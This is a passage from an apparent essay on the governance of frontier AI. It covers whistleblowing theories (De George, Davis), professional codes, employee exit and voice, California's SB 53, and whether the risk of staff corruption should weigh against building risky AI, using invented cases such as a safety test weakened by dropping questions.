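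The analogy with nuclear weapons also fails because the trigger for a response is harder to identify with AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable once the bombs have gone off, but a bid for AI dominance may look from outside like a company training its next product. A president would have to rely on intelligence reports to decide whether to sabotage a rival's project, and he would have a motive to believe the worst, because sabotage would also help his own country's companies. He could test himself by asking whether he would accept sabotage of an American project that looked the same.

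Nuclear deterrence has worked so far without anyone carrying out the threat, but sabotage would probably happen fairly often, in secret, and mostly without disaster. The officials who ordered it would get used to it, and each attack that passed without incident would make the next seem safer, just as safe shuttle flights did for NASA. Habit could therefore corrupt these officials even if they never set out to corrupt themselves.

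The threat "If you race, we will race too" is much more like Kavka's, at least when made by a leader who believes that a second competitor would only add to the danger. If the rival starts anyway, a good leader would see no point in joining, and a rival who knows this has little to fear. By Kavka's reasoning, the country might do better with a leader reckless enough to mean the threat. But Kavka's nation needs its vengefulness for a single occasion, which it hopes will never come. A reckless president would make decisions about his own country's AI every week, including how much testing it needs, and he would probably be reckless about those too.

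### A strong and smart president

In September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying in remarks reported by Axios that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was right that safety depends partly on the people in charge, because someone has to enforce the law. He is also more accountable than a founder, since voters chose him. But a president can use strength and intelligence for any purpose. Bendahan and colleagues gave the leaders in their study an intelligence test, and they don't list intelligence among the traits that affected how much worse the leaders' behaviour became.

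There is a serious case for leaving much to a leader's judgment in a crisis, because people write rules with past emergencies in mind and the next one may be different. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, and a stricter procedure might have led to a worse outcome. An AI crisis could also move faster than a legislature. Congress could hardly have acted as quickly as the White House did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, whether or not that decision was right.

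Even trusted leaders can be wrong about the facts. In October 1962, American ships were dropping practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Historians dispute the details. The captain may have been a decent man who was hot, exhausted and mistaken, and he needed somebody in a position to disagree.

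Let *q* be the chance that a leader would use a free hand well, *G* the good that would come of it, and *L* the loss if he used it badly. Giving him a free hand is worth it only if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

If the loss would be ten times the gain, *q* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If the loss could be human extinction, *q* must be far higher. Few people are that sure of any politician or chief executive, and the experiments suggest that *q* may fall once that person has the power. People who give unchecked power to a president they trust also give it to the next president, whom they may not trust.

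A limit can also help a good leader. If a donor or an impatient investor wants her to hurry a release, she can say that she isn't allowed to. Foreign rivals can check a law much more easily than they can judge her character, so they have less reason to race on the assumption that she is lying. But the limit will occasionally stop her from doing the right thing.

That drawback is smaller if a president or chief executive can switch a system off on his own authority, when there may be no time to consult anyone, but needs other people's agreement to release one. A company can usually restart a model it has stopped, but nobody can recall one whose weights are already on thousands of computers. A president could also abuse the power to stop things, for instance by shutting down a company that had annoyed him, but a court could order him to let it start again.

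## Professional duties: objecting, disclosing and leaving

If a chief executive needs other people's agreement to release a model, those people need to know the test results, which sometimes only a few employees know. A civil engineer in those employees' position can consult a professional code that sets out her duties to the public as well as to her employer. Computing also has professional codes, which are fairly demanding on paper.

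### The ACM and IEEE codes

The best-known professional codes come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE, a society of electrical and electronics engineers. IEEE members agree to put public safety first, to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. Under ACM (2018), members must report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing those risks while the system is in use, or not deploy it.

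Every frontier model probably meets that last description. Companies can claim to comply because they keep testing their models after release, but neither code specifies what result should make them withdraw one. A structural engineer can look up the load a floor must bear, but Petra has nowhere to look up an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and neither code settles whether Hubinger should carry on at 10%. The ACM partly anticipated this problem by giving professionals a duty to see that somebody develops a proper standard of care where none exists for systems that society depends on. The lack of a standard therefore doesn't excuse Petra, though she could arguably satisfy the duty by sitting on a standards committee.

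ACM also warns that careless reports of risk can do harm, and it lets members reveal confidential evidence of a violation only to "appropriate authorities". Under that wording, Callum may take his test results to Denise but not to a newspaper. This restriction is sensible when the results would help someone make a pathogen, but much less sensible when no authority has the power to act.

Neither society can do much to a member who ignores its code. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, as a doctor does to practise medicine, and an AI researcher can have a fine career without joining either body. ACM handles complaints only about its own members. Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of its code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some people under the old code, but "It didn't happen a lot".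 ACM now prefers to talk to offenders. He suggested that an organisation that let an employee go on bullying people at a conference might not be invited back.

Licensing AI researchers wouldn't fix this by itself, because a licensing board would also need a standard of acceptable risk before it could revoke anyone's license. In the meantime, the codes can help a little when an engineer refuses an assignment. The ACM code makes a professional's own ethical judgment the final guide to whether she accepts work, so she can say that she is following her profession's rules and not just being difficult, though this would help her more if her colleagues had read the code.

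### De George and Davis on whistleblowing

An employee can report a problem inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority or to the media. Going to the media raises the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). Many business ethicists think any whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firms some loyalty. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of work for money, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains. But most people at AI companies have also promised to keep secrets, and Novakovic points out in *Corporate whistleblowing* (2023) that someone who rightly breaks a promise may still owe an apology or compensation.

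The business ethicist Richard De George worked out the standard theory in 1981, in a paper about the Ford Pinto. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists his five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her superior and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
3. She has tried the other internal channels, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
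4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

In De George's theory, whistleblowing is permissible if the first three of his five conditions are met, and a duty if all five are. He concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public.

The fifth condition is there because whistleblowers often suffer badly. Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its regulator to deal with financial planners who were giving elderly customers ruinous advice, before going to the media in 2013. His disclosures helped bring about a royal commission, and he later received the Order of Australia, but Novakovic reports that he lost his job and his family and developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Tyler Shultz's family paid hundreds of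 thousands of dollars in legal fees after he reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator. De George doesn't think anyone has to make sacrifices like these for a disclosure that probably won't work.

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objected that De George's theory doesn't fit the whistleblowers we know about, because they seldom have good reason to expect success and some have no harm left to prevent. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned about the shuttle's seals. When Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission on Challenger, the crew were already dead. Davis thought Boisjoly had to speak because his silence would have helped his company mislead the commission.

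In Davis's theory, the duty to speak comes from complicity. Whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", he writes in a passage quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*. An employee must reveal what she knows from her work if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it if she keeps quiet. She has this duty even if she doesn't expect speaking up to prevent anything.

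### A weakened safety test

Suppose Callum's team wrote 200 questions to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. Nine days before the release, he discovers that the model passed only because someone dropped the 40 questions on which it was most helpful. The file on Denise's desk contains the new score but no record of the change.

Callum should first find out why the questions were removed. Some of them may have been faulty, and he needs good grounds for his belief on either theory. Suppose the questions were sound, but his manager tells him to drop the matter.

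De George's first condition requires that the product *will* do serious harm. A car that catches fire meets it, but Callum can say only that the model may make an attack slightly more likely, so the condition would never allow him to speak. It is better to let a serious risk of harm satisfy the condition, as most people would if a company shipped a drug after deleting the worst trial results. Callum may then speak once he has tried the internal channels, though with nine days left he needn't try them all. He has the original questions as evidence, and telling Denise will probably work because she can refuse approval, so he has a duty to tell her.

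If Denise had no such power, De George would permit Callum to speak but not require it. This standard is lenient on Callum, but under it employees owe the public least where regulators are weakest, which is also where the public most needs employees to speak.

Davis would require Callum to speak in both cases, since his team's test is now helping to deceive an official. The theories differ about other people as well:

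| Who knows about the dropped questions | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Callum, if Denise can stop the release | Must speak | Must speak |
| Callum, if nobody is likely to act | May speak | Must speak |
| A payroll clerk with the same documents, if Denise can stop the release | Must speak | Need not speak |
| Callum after he resigns, if Denise can stop the release | Must speak | Probably need not speak |

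The last two rows count against Davis's account. The clerk could protect many people with one email, and it seems wrong to excuse her because she only runs the payroll. It would also be odd if Callum could end his duty by resigning quietly on Friday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related objection that Davis's account covers only current insiders and so leaves out famous cases such as that of Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. If whistleblowing were mainly about avoiding one's own complicity, it would also be hard to see why governments protect whistleblowers and sometimes pay them.

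Still, Davis explains why Callum should feel that this is his problem more than the clerk's, and De George does not. One could accept both duties, a general one to prevent serious harm when it is fairly easy and a stricter one not to let one's own work deceive people. Telling Denise may not end Callum's complicity, though. If she approves the model anyway, he is no longer deceiving anyone, but the model still contains his repairs. If the release is itself wrong, he would also have to stop work.

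Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* sets out Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's view that wrongdoing is a failure of the organisation, and that reporting it should be part of everyone's ordinary job rather than left to one person's conscience. Jing replies that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open. A frontier AI company keeps secrets for good reasons as well as bad ones, so its staff will sometimes have to rely on their consciences anyway.

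### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and those are now their usual names. Managers listen more to someone who could leave, but they stop hearing from her once she does. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and the rest put up with the trains.

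Many people at AI companies make the same argument for staying. The forum thread *Do you work at an AI lab?* opens with a plea for employees to resign. One commenter, who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, advised them to stay. He argued that their replacements would be nearly as good at making models more capable and would care much less about the danger. He also wanted worried employees to remain so that many of them might one day press for a pause together.

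Departures can destroy the chance that staff refusals will stop an unsafe release, without anyone noticing. Suppose (with invented figures) that 300 of a company's engineers would refuse to work on a release that skipped its safety tests, and that the company can cope with up to 250 refusals. Over a few years, 60 of the 300 resign, and one in ten of their replacements would also refuse. That leaves 246 who would refuse, so the company can go ahead. It could still have done so if any one of the 60 had stayed, so no single resignation did any harm on its own.

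But the 300 may never refuse, and in the meantime they are building the models. Hirschman saw this danger in officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. As the war got worse, they became surer that they had to stay to prevent something worse still. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, described how the government tamed such doubters by giving them the role of dissenter. Johnson used to greet one aide with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The role let the aide feel he had done his duty and let everyone else feel they had heard the other side. Callum may be playing the same role for Petra's colleagues. Hirschman thought that people like him could still be useful if they resigned at the decisive moment, but someone who has repeatedly found reasons to stay will probably find another when that moment comes.

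Those who stay also lend the company their skill and reputation. As critics of safety jobs complain, this can help the company recruit people like Coxon and fend off regulation, even if it ignores what its safety researchers find.

Objecting inside a company may also be less effective than it looks. Employees may censor themselves even when an outside reviewer asks for their views, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Some worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. A release or a higher share price also benefits all the staff, so objecting could cost colleagues money. The paper recommends interviews that staff trust to be anonymous and a clear explanation of what they can legally say.

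Companies hold most of the evidence that would show which effect is larger. If departures make a company worse, then after a wave of them its staff should raise fewer objections, and managers should delay fewer releases in response. If respected people help the company by staying, then hiring should become harder after they leave, and more of the candidates who decline offers should mention their departures. A worried employee could collect her own evidence by listing each decision she changed in the past year. An empty list wouldn't prove that she has no influence, since her presence may deter bad proposals, but two empty lists in a row would be hard to explain that way.

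The 2024 resignations at OpenAI look like a natural test of the claim that leaving makes things worse. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned, and so did William Saunders, who worked on the same problem and compared the company to the Titanic. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy, had resigned hours before the two leaders, according to NDTV. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which seems to support the claim. But Leike said that OpenAI had already put products ahead of safety, so the decline in safety may have caused the departures. OpenAI was also still able to pause some training in 2026, though only after real break-ins.

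### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2018 Google was helping the US defence department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

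The defence department continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. The protest probably prevented little harm, so it did poorly by De George's standard, but it did rather well by Davis's because for several years thousands of people avoided contributing to something they thought wrong. Google's managers also became less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 they fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel.

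The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements began when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained similar terms. Within a week OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Few protests in AI have had such a clear result, probably because the demand was specific and the company lost little by meeting it once the public knew.

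That June, a group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

Employees have far more power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of some 770 staff said they might move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. No group of comparable size has used that power to stop a release. In the forum thread, one commenter proposed a strike to move people from capabilities to safety, another suggested a union, and a third worried that a union would put salaries ahead of survival. That worry seems fair, given that OpenAI's staff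 were about to sell shares when they supported Altman.

The July 2026 letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", is the largest public statement by AI workers about the danger so far. By September several chief executives were using the same language, but the government's review framework was still voluntary. The letter may have made it easier for executives to talk about pacing, though the summer's break-ins could also explain why they did. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is fairly safe, so it is weak evidence of what the signers would do if a release went ahead against their advice. The letter did show signers how many others were worried.

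The US defence department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two limits, no mass surveillance of Americans at home and no fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February 2026 Amodei said the company could not in good conscience give them up. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

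The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep some of its commitments even when doing so hurts the company. Those commitments were narrow, since Anthropic was willing to do most military work and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because present models aren't reliable enough. The case also shows unusually clearly how one supplier can replace another, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said that it had similar limits, though it accepted the wording about lawful purposes. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard, but otherwise it kept Anthropic's models out of uses that the department can now pursue with another company's models.

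### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Sometimes the organisation itself has to tell an outsider about a danger. OpenAI was late to notify Australia of a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ACM expects professionals to make sure people affected by a data breach are told in a clear and timely way, but it doesn't set a deadline.

A company can have decent reasons to delay a public announcement. It may not know at first what happened, and the announcement can show other attackers where the security hole is. But these are poor reasons to delay warning the people who run the portal, because only those people can close the hole and check whose records were seen. A short, uncertain warning on the first day is more useful to them than a complete report a month later.

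The company also has a conflict of interest, since it decides when to reveal something that will embarrass it. De George's second and third conditions give little help, because there is no one above the company to report to. An employee who knows about such a breach, and knows that nobody has told the victims, is in much the same position as Callum. If she wrote part of the system involved, or part of the internal report that management is withholding, Davis would say she has to speak. She could reduce the need for heroism by getting her company to agree in advance on a deadline for warning victims, and on who will warn them if management misses it.

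### What the law protects

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers matter especially in AI because outsiders can't easily inspect the systems, and companies can use trade secret and copyright law to resist disclosure. A 2016 US statute helps a little by letting people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

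Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can take an enormous risk without breaking any law. American protections are also generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observed. *Certified Safe* (2024) therefore recommended extra protections and rewards for staff at frontier companies, who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of losing their shares.

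California was the first state to pass a law aimed at this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish or silence certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates.

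These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Callum qualifies, but Petra probably doesn't, however well she knows the model. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. That law could protect her here, because SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that hides 40 dropped questions may well have made one. Neither statute clearly protects her if she goes to a journalist first.

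SB 53 also requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of such an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a foreign health portal that hurt nobody might not count. The act also doesn't require the company to tell the foreign government.

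Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, and the Senate bill went to committee. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Employers couldn't make them waive this protection. Until Congress passes a similar law, an engineer's legal protection depends partly on which state she works in. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

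Even the best of these laws mostly help only after a company has retaliated. A court can give Callum his job back and make the company pay his lawyers, but it can't make his old team welcome him back. The company's lawyers will also have months to argue that it dismissed him for something else. SB 53 makes that argument harder to win, because once he shows that his report contributed to the dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. So before he goes to Denise, he should talk to a lawyer of his own and keep a dated record of what he told his manager and how his manager replied.

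## Should the risk of corruption count in decisions to build or deploy AI?

A whistleblower law can protect Callum if he objects to a release, but it can't help if five years in the job have left him with no objection to make. So a company deciding whether to build a dangerous system should perhaps ask what the work will do to the people whose judgment it will later rely on. The argument goes like this:

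1. Building or governing dangerous AI tends to worsen the judgment of the people who do it.
2. The safety of the project depends on their later judgment.
3. So the project is less safe than its founders' present intentions suggest.
4. It is also bad in itself when people become morally worse.
5. So the risk of corruption is a pro tanto reason against the project, or for outside checks on it.

Steps 1 to 3 give an instrumental reason, which is that bad judgment makes disasters more likely. Step 4 gives a non-instrumental reason, which would still count if nobody outside the company were ever harmed.

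Step 1 is the weakest. The evidence on drift and self-interest shows that honest people's standards can slip, but nobody has measured how often this happens at AI companies. People who resign mostly describe pressure. In February 2026, the same week that Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Neither showed that the pressure had made anyone worse. "Tends to" is therefore probably too strong, but the argument requires only that the chance of corruption is substantial and that founders don't allow for it enough.

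Step 2 is much stronger. An AI company trains new models all the time, and for each one somebody has to decide what to test and whether a bad result matters. The company therefore keeps depending on its staff's judgment, whereas a finished dam stays up even if its engineers' judgment later declines.

The philosopher W. D. Ross defended something like step 4 in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones, and thought everyone would judge the first better. A hedonist could reply that we prefer the first world only because virtuous people usually make life more pleasant, and we can't ignore that when we compare the two worlds. But anyone who rejects step 4 can still reach the conclusion through steps 1 to 3.

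### When should a careful company stay out?

Suppose Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic are right that no other company will act responsibly, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of the race. If the company joins and keeps its safety commitments, the chance falls to 16%. If it joins and abandons them, the chance rises to 26%, because the world then has one more strong and careless competitor. (All these figures are invented.)

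Let *k* be the chance that the company keeps its commitments. The risk after it joins, in per cent, is

16*k* + 26(1 − *k*) = 26 − 10*k*

which is below 20 only if *k* is greater than 60%. A founder who is 90% sure of himself and his successors expects to cut the risk to 17%. If the true figure is 50%, he raises it to 21%. With eight billion people exposed, the difference between 17% and 21% is 320 million expected deaths, and it comes entirely from a mistake about what sort of people will be running the company in a few years.

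Corruption can change the answer even if it is unlikely, because investors, bankruptcy or a new chief executive could also make the company abandon its commitments. If these other risks create a 25% chance that it does, corruption only has to add 15 percentage points to bring *k* down to 60%.

The threshold depends heavily on the rivals. If the risk without the careful company were 25%, the company would need to be only 10% sure of keeping its commitments, but if the risk were 17%, it would need to be 90% sure. So a founder who thinks his rivals are reckless has less reason to worry about his own future character. But a founder who wants to join them would like to believe they are reckless, so he should get someone with no stake in the company to estimate the risk without it.

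He will struggle to estimate *k* from experience. People founded several frontier companies to stop a rival they trusted less, and Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, counts xAI among them, but the sample is still tiny. People also disagree about which of these companies have broken their word, and some commitments should be broken, as Anthropic's defenders say of its old pledge to pause. In the example we stipulate that abandoning commitments makes things worse, but in a real case someone has to argue that it did. Still, this history hardly supports an estimate of 95%.

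The founder's option to drop out if things go wrong is a much better safeguard if somebody else can force him to do it. He may not notice that things have gone wrong, because his own judgment may have slipped, and by then he will also have thousands of employees and a share price to think about.

The same reasoning applies to a single release. Suppose skipping a safety test adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk and makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to skip each of the next five tests, each of which would add the same risk if skipped. The later lapses then add an expected 5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05 points. An executive who considers only the current release therefore misses a third of the total added risk.

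### Is anyone's character worth worrying about when billions of lives are at stake?

An obvious objection to counting corruption is that the characters of a few thousand engineers are trivial compared with human survival. Hardly anyone can believe John Henry Newman's claim, made in 1850, that it would be better for everyone on earth to starve in agony than for one soul to commit a single small sin. If a company's joining AI development would certainly cut the risk to humanity from 20% to 16%, the company would be making a dreadful mistake by staying out to protect its staff's characters, and an engineer who refused to take part to protect her own might be guilty of moral self-indulgence.

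This defeats step 4 as a reason against a project that would clearly save many lives. It doesn't weaken steps 1 to 3, which are also about survival. The bigger the stakes, the more it matters whether the people in charge can still think clearly. Step 4 is also still a good reason for easy precautions. Mine owners owe miners protection from dust even when the coal is worth digging, and an AI company could likewise avoid giving someone like Denise a job that consists of signing what she can't check.

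Another objection is that the argument counts corruption twice. If the founder has already allowed for his staff's possible corruption in his 60%, he shouldn't subtract more for it. That is correct, so the instrumental reason belongs only in the estimate of *k*. In practice, the usual danger is that founders don't count corruption at all, because they estimate *k* from their present intentions. The non-instrumental reason isn't included in any of the risk figures, so adding it separately is not double counting.

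Adults may also risk their own characters, as we accept when we let people become bailiffs or tabloid reporters. But their consent answers only step 4, because it doesn't cover risks to other people. An airline pilot may damage his liver by drinking at home, but he may not drink before a flight, because the passengers haven't agreed to the risk. Even as an answer to step 4, consent is weaker than it looks, since people who join AI companies know very little about how the job might change what they think.

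### Critics and regulators are corruptible too

A campaigner whose income depends on alarming people has a motive to stay alarmed, and a regulator may want a job at the company she regulates. So it would be silly to use the risk of corruption as an argument against AI companies alone. If a job is likely to worsen someone's judgment, that is a reason for checks on that person.

One corruptible group can still usefully check another. Suppose Callum's team misses 20% of serious faults and an outside reviewer also misses 20%. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only 4% of faults will get past both. If they have the same friends and are paid by the same people, the figure could be close to 20%. A good check therefore needs people whose biases differ from the company's.

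A reader may worry most that nobody can test the charge. Anyone can tell Petra that her job has corrupted her, and her denial wouldn't settle the matter, because a corrupted person would deny it too. Critics do use the charge loosely. When Pope Leo XIV asked AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", the investor Marc Andreessen mocked him with a meme and later deleted the posts. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* treated the episode as part of a wider trend of the industry's mask slipping. A mask hides what somebody was already like, so this description implies that the industry had become less embarrassed rather than worse.

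The best reply is to use the argument from corruption to support rules for everyone in a position, whatever their character, rather than charges against individuals. A judge steps down from her brother's trial even though nobody has shown that she would favour him, and nobody takes this as an insult. The argument doesn't justify calling Petra corrupt, which would require evidence about her, such as a record of what she once said would make her stop.

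### Choosing a job

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) answers "it's complicated". It treats character as part of the career capital that a job builds or damages, along with skills and contacts. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against joining because the people around employees may change their minds for reasons they wouldn't endorse. The warning was stronger in the original version, in which some experts advised people always to assume that their workplace affects them psychologically.

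According to the updated review, a complete reversal is unlikely because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. That is mildly reassuring, but Petra could keep saying 5% for the rest of her career and gradually stop acting as if it were true.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer to whether someone should work at a frontier AI company is always "No", because these companies mainly produce research that brings uncontrollable machines closer. If that is right, the case against working there doesn't depend on the risk of corruption. That risk matters most for people like Callum, whose work might do more good than harm if he keeps his judgment.

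Much of the advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* addresses step 1. It says the jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Most applicants would probably say that about themselves, so a former colleague who has seen them disagree with a boss would be a better judge. It also advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. And it warns them to watch for changes of role, because some companies have reportedly suggested other jobs to applicants for safety work. If Callum's manager asks him to help Petra's team for a month, he should set an end date before he starts.

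Being ready to quit matters too. The 2023 version suggested savings worth 6 to 12 months of expenses. If Petra can afford to leave, she has less need to convince herself that she should stay, though savings can't keep her judgment sound.

Fear, like money, can change people. In a comment on the review, a former software worker described representing about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, after which the personnel department called him to intimidating meetings about trivial remarks. He couldn't prove that this was retaliation, but he became paranoid and kept quiet from then on. This is one man's recollection of an ordinary software company, but it suggests that people who join an organization in order to speak up may become less willing to do so.

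More recently, 80,000 Hours told frontier company staff in *What should you do next?* that their influence "may disappear soon". Staff could treat that as an excuse to stay a little longer, or as a reason to act sooner and leave less time for drift. It would be safer for Callum to plan how he will use his influence over the next six months than to spend ten years accumulating more.

Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software for reading and learning, faced a milder version of the choice. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023), he asked whether he may build a reading tool on top of other people's language models. He decided he could, under conditions. He would not work on AI that was likely to displace jobs directly, that someone could directly use as a weapon, or that could cause disastrous accidents. He accepted that this ruled out self-driving cars, though he disliked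 the conclusion because so many people die on the roads. He also resolved not to do AI work "if I believe it's morally corroding me".

Few people in the field have written down a rule like that last one, and it deserves credit. Its weakness is the word "believe", because corruption is hard to detect in oneself. He noticed that the idea of any AI project had made him feel "quite contorted" a month earlier, and that after much deliberation he felt far calmer, with only a hint of motivated reasoning left. Good deliberation and successful rationalisation would both produce that calm.

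His other commitments depend less on how he feels. Anyone can see whether he has started working on self-driving cars, and he published the list where the patrons who fund his research could read it. He also promised to collect individual stories of people whom AI had harmed, which addresses step 1 by making it harder for him to think of those people as an abstraction. His promise to give the public a way to tell him to withdraw a system addresses step 2, since the outcome would depend less on his judgment alone.

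### Company rules

Companies can reduce the first problem by paying people differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is sensible, but the company's own staff assess the same risks and do hold equity, and their assessments come first and often matter more. If shares would compromise an outsider's independence, they probably affect Callum too, even if loyalty affects him more. The company could fairly answer that it never claimed its own staff were independent, but then it needs someone else to check their work.

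Committing in advance addresses step 2. If a company decides today what it will do if a test fails, less depends on who works there at the time. But somebody still has to decide whether the test has failed, and Anthropic has recently shown how hard that can be.

Anthropic had set itself a threshold, which it would reach when its AI sped up research enough for the company to make two years' progress in one. By then it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine the claim for 11 weeks. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure,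 though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood. None of this shows bad faith. Progress may have sped up between August and October, and METR's range includes figures well below two. But judging whether progress had reached "two years in one" turned out to need a great deal of judgment, even though the threshold sounds easy to measure. Anthropic could have left less to judgment by also stating who would decide and what it would do if the estimate were uncertain. For instance, it could have said that the safeguards must be in place once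 an outside estimate's range includes the threshold.

A company also relies on its staff to say when it has crossed a line, but it can dismiss them. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons it gave them were weak. OpenAI later said there had been a bigger breach of trust, without saying what, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but its remaining safety researchers can't tell, and may become more careful about what they say. A company could avoid this by letting an outside body review any dismissal of someone whose job is to assess risk. That would address step 2, because people who disagree with the executives would stay at the company.

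### Evaluators inside the building

An outside check can make a doubtful project worth starting. Suppose the careful company in the example has only a 50% chance of keeping its commitments, so that joining would raise the risk from 20% to 21%. If outside evaluators could make it keep its commitments in half the cases where it would otherwise abandon them, *k* would rise to 75% and the risk would fall to 18.5%. The company should therefore join only if the evaluators are in place.

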